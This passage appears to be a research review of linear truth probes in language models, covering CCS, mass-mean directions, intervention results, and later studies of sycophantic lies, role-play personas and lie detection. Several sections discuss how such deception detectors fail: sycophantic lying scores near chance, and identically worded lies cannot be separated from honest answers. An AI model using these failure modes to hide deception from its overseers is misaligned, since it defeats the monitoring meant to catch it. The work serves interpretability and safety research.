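A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. They gave the model several Spanish–English statements, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and then one more for the model to label. In the 2023 version, they added a multiple of a probe's direction to the layer-10 activations at the last word and full stop of that final statement. The directions came from probes trained on other data, such as the city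 statements.

For true statements, the best intervention changed the model's output from an average 77% probability of TRUE to an 89% probability of FALSE. Applying it to the earlier statements in the prompt had no effect, so it did not work by making one label more likely in general.

The revision reports these results as a normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. Write D⁺ for unaltered true statements, D⁻ for unaltered false ones, and D* for false ones after the intervention. Then

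NIE (false to true) = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The true-to-false effect is defined the same way, with true and false swapped. In 2023 D⁺ was 0.55 and D⁻ was −0.45, so the older results are easy to convert. The table shows effects for directions trained on cities and their negations, with false to true first and true to false second.

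| Method | LLaMA-13B (2023 version, converted) | LLaMA-2-13B (2024 revision) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.88 / 1.34 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.86 / 1.14 | 0.31 / 0.73 |

Mass-mean has a large advantage in the revision, though it narrows in the 70B model. In the 2023 figures, all three methods were almost equal at turning false into true. For those figures, Marks and Tegmark chose the best strength separately for each direction. Mass-mean needed shifts of 15 and 9 times the distance between the average false and average true statement, whereas a perfectly aligned direction should need a shift about equal to that distance. Such large shifts probably push the activations well outside their normal range.

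In 2023 the mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset moved false statements from −0.45 to 0.23, about as far as the direction from cities alone, which reached 0.25. Converted to the NIE, its effects were 0.68 and 0.74. Marks and Tegmark called the effect of the "likely" probes small and inconsistent, which fits the logistic-regression direction better than the mass-mean one. The mass-mean direction again steered surprisingly well in the revision. A direction that is poor at telling true from false can therefore still change the model's answer, so intervention results are evidence about truth only when read alongside the transfer results.

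Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that neither kind of evidence answers Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about common belief, because their statements are all uncontroversial.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Four months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract answers based on common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. Many heads were useless for predicting truthfulness, but the probe on the best one was 83% accurate. While the model wrote its answers, they shifted the outputs of the best heads in the truthful direction at every token.

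Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot score well by declining to answer. For Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For plain LLaMA-7B, it was 30.5% without modification, 33.4% with the CCS direction, 34.8% with the weights of a trained probe as the direction, and 42.3% with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark named their probe after this last method, called "mass mean shift".

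Stronger shifts made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. When each method could learn from only 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% when shown some example answers and 43.5% with the intervention. The intervention therefore shows that these directions affect what a model writes, but it did not clearly beat prompting as a way to get truthful answers.

### Why a model would have such a direction

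*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to encode truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so detecting one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict.

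They trained small transformers on four-part sequences: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first is correct reduces uncertainty about the second by the binary entropy of ρ. This reduction is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, and a linear truth encoding emerged even at ρ = 0.99.

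Their one-layer model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the one it read. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. During training, the model first memorised the facts and only later separated true from false.

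In this setting, "true" means "usually paired with this subject in the training data". If large models acquire their truth direction in the same way, that direction would follow what most of their training text says, even where most of the text is wrong.

### One direction or many

The puzzle about negation is now largely solved. *Truth is Universal* found two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips when a statement is negated, which behave much like the coordinates t and a above. A probe using the general direction detected about 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Bürger said the general direction could still be a combination of other features rather than a basic feature of the model.

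Two later studies found that the problem depends on the model and the layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes did worse than chance on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and better than chance on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though a probe can beat chance and still make many errors.

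*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on city statements scored close to 0 on the negated versions, but by the middle layers they generalised well. The direction that flips with "not" was stronger than the general truth direction at layer 7, equalled it at layer 12, and then faded. *Truth is Universal* had examined layer 12, so its two-dimensional picture seems to describe one stage in the computation.

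Poulis and colleagues also found limits unrelated to negation. Truth became readable much later in the network for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, and probes transferred poorly to these tasks. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions and sometimes improved transfer between factual tasks.

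Researchers still disagree about how far the general truth direction extends. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Training on a mixture of tasks did not help much on a task left out of the mixture.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist in a model. They point out that ordinary angles between directions are misleading because activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of the space's 8,192 dimensions. An angle weighted by that variation predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle). In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logical,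 fictional and ethical, generally worked on the others.

The probes failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, asked again after a self-described expert had said they preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. Some of these switches may be honest deference rather than lies, and a good truth probe should not flag those. But the failure was worse in chat models than in the base models they came from, which suggests that the training that turns a model into an assistant moves its representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood.

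A single probe trained on all the domains, including sycophancy, worked well on all of them. This is consistent with the result of Azizian and colleagues, who tested on tasks that were not in the probe's training data. A direction can cover every known kind of falsehood and still fail on a new kind, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may miss new forms of deception.

Their interventions also complicate the causal claim. In Llama-8B, most domain-specific directions slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly lowered it. Marks and Tegmark had instead measured how a model labels a statement already in its prompt. A direction may control that judgement but do little to make the model's own answers more truthful.

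## Farquhar et al.: unsupervised probes find whatever stands out

CCS did well on Marks and Tegmark's statements, where truth was one of the main things that varied, but ordinary text varies in many other ways. A group at Google had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS recovered from a model with the claims in the model's output, but could not get CCS to work well enough. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS and similar methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

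### Two theorems about the loss

Theorem 1 concerns any yes/no property h of questions, coded as 1 or 0. It could be whether the question begins with "What". Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because, for every question, either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's averaged prediction is h, so the probe sorts questions by their first word, yet its loss is as low as that of a perfect truth probe.

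Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions that way. On each question where the original probe gives the unwanted answer, the new probe subtracts both of the original's probabilities from one. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer and leaves the consistency loss at 0.01.

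In this example, the original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near zero but not near one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), for this theorem and all their experiments. The theorem also holds for the original loss, because swapping the two probabilities leaves that loss unchanged.

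Both theorems work because the loss is computed separately for each question, so it doesn't require the answers to different questions to have anything in common. They show that if CCS succeeds, its success must depend on which features the model represents prominently, and on the prompt and the training procedure, because the logic of the loss cannot explain it. But they do not prove that a linear probe can compute an arbitrary classifier from a model's activations, or that training would find it.

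### The five experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice on three models. Chinchilla-70B is a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters, T5-11B is a model Burns and colleagues had also studied, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA on the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts points into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

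The first experiment used film reviews, each appearing twice, once followed by the label "positive" and once by "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for all three methods. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS sorted them perfectly by the word with many random seeds but not with others. On a topic-classification dataset, however, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, and T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the effect.

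The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. The wording made this result more likely, since a reader told that everyone copies Alice would expect the next answer to match hers.

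In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of earlier texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. It never gave her opinion on the text in question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would be expected to give on new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate throughout, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect. The result is also ambiguous, because each text ended by reporting which choice Alice "says", so a probe that matched her expected answer was right about that sentence even though it was wrong about the topic.

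The fourth experiment varied the prompt's wording instead of adding a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla probes did poorly with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not the instruction was addressed to a "Professor Smith". Farquhar and colleagues argued that such details should not affect a method that detects knowledge.

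A later replication suggests that the literal instruction makes the answer stand out more, rather than helping the model work it out. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried the same three prompts on Mistral-7B with a different set of tricky claims. Logistic regression was 81% accurate with every prompt, so the information was equally available each time. With the literal instruction, PCA's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% and CCS's from 66% to 73%.

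Last, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). CCS and PCA always agreed more often than independence would predict. The researchers took this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition contributes little. This is the weakest of the five results, because any two methods that use the same activations will tend to make errors on the same questions. The researchers also described PCA as ignoring consistency, although the variance it maximises partly measures consistency.

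### How the same word in both halves can mislead a probe

A commenter on Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' post presenting the paper objected that the banana result should be impossible. A probe that detects only the added word gives both halves of a pair the same value, 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". Its consistency loss is 1 on every pair, the worst possible score.

The reply was that the probe reads the exclusive-or (XOR) of the added word and the label, a feature that depends on whether the two "match". If each is coded as +1 or −1, their product carries the same information:

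| Text ends with | Label a | Word b | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Within each pair the product takes opposite values, so a probe that tracks it has a low loss. On the "positive" half the product equals b, so the probe's outputs sort the pairs by the added word. Normalisation doesn't remove the product. Subtracting the separate means of the "positive" and "negative" texts removes a, which is constant within each group, but leaves the product unchanged because it averages zero in both groups.

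Truth is also a product of this form. Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The completed text is true when s and a agree, so its truth value is sa. Subtracting the second half of a pair from the first leaves 2s from the truth feature and 2b from the distracting one. PCA on the differences will pick whichever feature the model represents more strongly. A normalisation that removed all such products would also remove truth.

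This explanation requires the model to represent "banana XOR positive" along a direction of its own, which the commenter thought very unlikely. The reply suggested that a model might do this because separate directions for a, b and their XOR let later layers compute any yes/no function of the two features with a simple weighted sum. The commenter then tested the idea on LLaMA-2-13B, expecting to refute it. Half of a set of city statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes could read the XOR of the name and the "not", though the model had no obvious use for it. When the commenter shuffled the model's weights, the probes did no better than they could without an XOR direction. The finding makes it puzzling that probes often transfer to new data, since a probe trained on data where b never changes cannot tell a from a XOR b. One partial explanation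 is that the XOR directions were less prominent than those for the basic features.

In the second experiment, the XOR indicates whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their "Alice" probe might detect only this match, in which case it would not show whether the model represents her beliefs.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues used the XOR account to design a remedy. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which cancels the label and every product that contains it but keeps the added word. They then sort the averages into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. The product ab is the same for all the "positive" texts among the "Banana" pairs, so subtracting their mean removes it but leaves truth, which varies within the cluster.

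On Mistral-7B with added random words, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. With Alice's explicit opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%.

The method relies on the cluster averages containing no information about the answer. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the "positive" texts in each cluster would be all true or all false, and the normalisation would remove that information. Laurito and colleagues found no sign of this in practice but said it needed more study.

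Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions generally had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the implicit-opinion result did not replicate on any of three models. Cluster normalisation made no difference to prompt sensitivity, and Laurito and colleagues did not claim that it could distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

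### Does a model represent many believers?

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, since what a particular person thinks rarely helps to predict text. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Networks can also store many more features than they have dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions, so there may be far too many truth-like features to check one by one.

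They also doubted that anyone could identify the right candidate on a short list. Barnes's suggestion relies on the human-opinion feature giving no clear answer to questions that only a superhuman model can answer. But a superhuman model might simulate other superhuman agents. A misaligned system would probably have a good model of an aligned one, and a system evaluating a claim might simulate an agent just like itself except that it is wrong about that claim. Such agents would be as confident and consistent as the system itself.

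The argument is plausible, but Farquhar and colleagues had little direct evidence for it. The banana probe doesn't track anyone's beliefs, and the Alice probe may only match words. They also looked for clear cases of CCS finding another entity's beliefs. For this they used propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They thought the cause might be a bug, a model that was too weak, probes that did not transfer to the test questions, or a false hypothesis. Most of them still put the probability that the hypothesis was right at about 90–95%, and one put it at 75%.

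Another commenter questioned whether Chinchilla could have any knowledge of its own. In this commenter's view, a model trained only to imitate human text contains nothing but simulated people, and a more stable point of view could arise only through later training as an assistant.

Farquhar and colleagues gave more than 95% probability to the claim that CCS was unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies. For unsupervised methods based on consistency in general, they gave 70%. They listed three things that would make them substantially more optimistic:

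- a demonstration, from the inner workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect that it will find the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has found.

### "Quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, published the same month, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's knowledge stays readable when it answers as an unreliable character. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

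The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to the hardest quarter in Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probes recovered:

recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53, came from a probe trained on Bob's labels in his contexts, and the ceiling, 0.87, came from one trained on the correct labels in Alice's. Logistic regression on contrast pairs reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the two. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. These results held in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes' predictions matched the model's false output instead of the correct answer.

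CCS and PCA each recovered 54%. One advantage was that they seldom switched to Bob's answers if they had worked well on Alice's. But when Mallen and colleagues trained them as their inventors intended, on all the questions in both characters' contexts, which needs no labels, CCS recovered only 15% and PCA 36%. Mixing prompt templates also hurt them. On Mistral 7B, CCS fell from 67% to −1% and PCA from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Both drops are to be expected if unsupervised methods follow whatever varies most.

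Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. It records the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and flags new cases with an unusual pattern. At best it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the model had not fully learned Bob's errors, so it was probably detecting more than the change of name.

Quirky models therefore show that a model's activations can still contain the correct answer when it outputs a wrong one. They don't show whether that answer is the model's own knowledge or Alice's, since Alice is also a character. The experiment counts her answers as the model's knowledge because they are correct.

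### Truth probes on role-playing models

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the same issue on models playing characters with false beliefs. They gave 15 historical personas, including Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. They scored both kinds with a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, using a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

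Fine-tuning the model on answers given in character raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. More thorough character training, which also had the model describe itself as the character, raised it by 0.124. The largest change, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model broadly malicious. The statements affected in that case denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

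How often the model defended false claims did not reliably show how far its probe scores had shifted. When challenged, it defended the persona's false claims 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% after character training. The emergently misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time, though its probe scores had moved more than twice as far as those of the character-trained model. Role-play did affect the scores somewhat, since under every method the persona's false beliefs scored higher relative to the falsehoods it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

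Von Klinski and colleagues found this kind of confusion is common. Most existing probes did well when the truthful answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a persona, but they could have done so by detecting the persona's instructions. Some of these probes did worse than chance when both answers followed the same instructions.

In three further tests, the false answer had a property that true answers usually have. In the first, it was the more likely text. In the second, it agreed with a belief attributed to the persona. In the third, it followed the instructions while the true answer did not. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three existing probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

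| Probe trained on | Separate instructions | Same persona instructions | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

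The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with both answers labelled by whether they were correct, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. Its success on the personas is better evidence, because it had not trained on any. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's instructions.

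Von Klinski and colleagues defined the model's own belief as whatever the default assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. This definition makes the test possible, but a probe that passes it has found the assistant's view. Farquhar and colleagues raised the question of whether that view is the model's own knowledge or one more character's. Cooney notes a related difficulty, that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt a false belief sincerely, so that its answer is no longer a lie.

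In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used cases in which a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence. When a model replies "I do not know the answer", it is lying if it can answer the question and honest if it cannot. Directions built by contrasting deceptive and honest characters mostly tracked the wording of a reply. On Llama and Qwen, the main directions did no better than random ones at telling lies from honest answers when the wording was identical.

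Al Zami and colleagues then built a "knowledge direction" without using any examples of the model's own lies. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activation for one set from the average for the other. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. It indicates whether the model can answer a question but doesn't reveal the answer.
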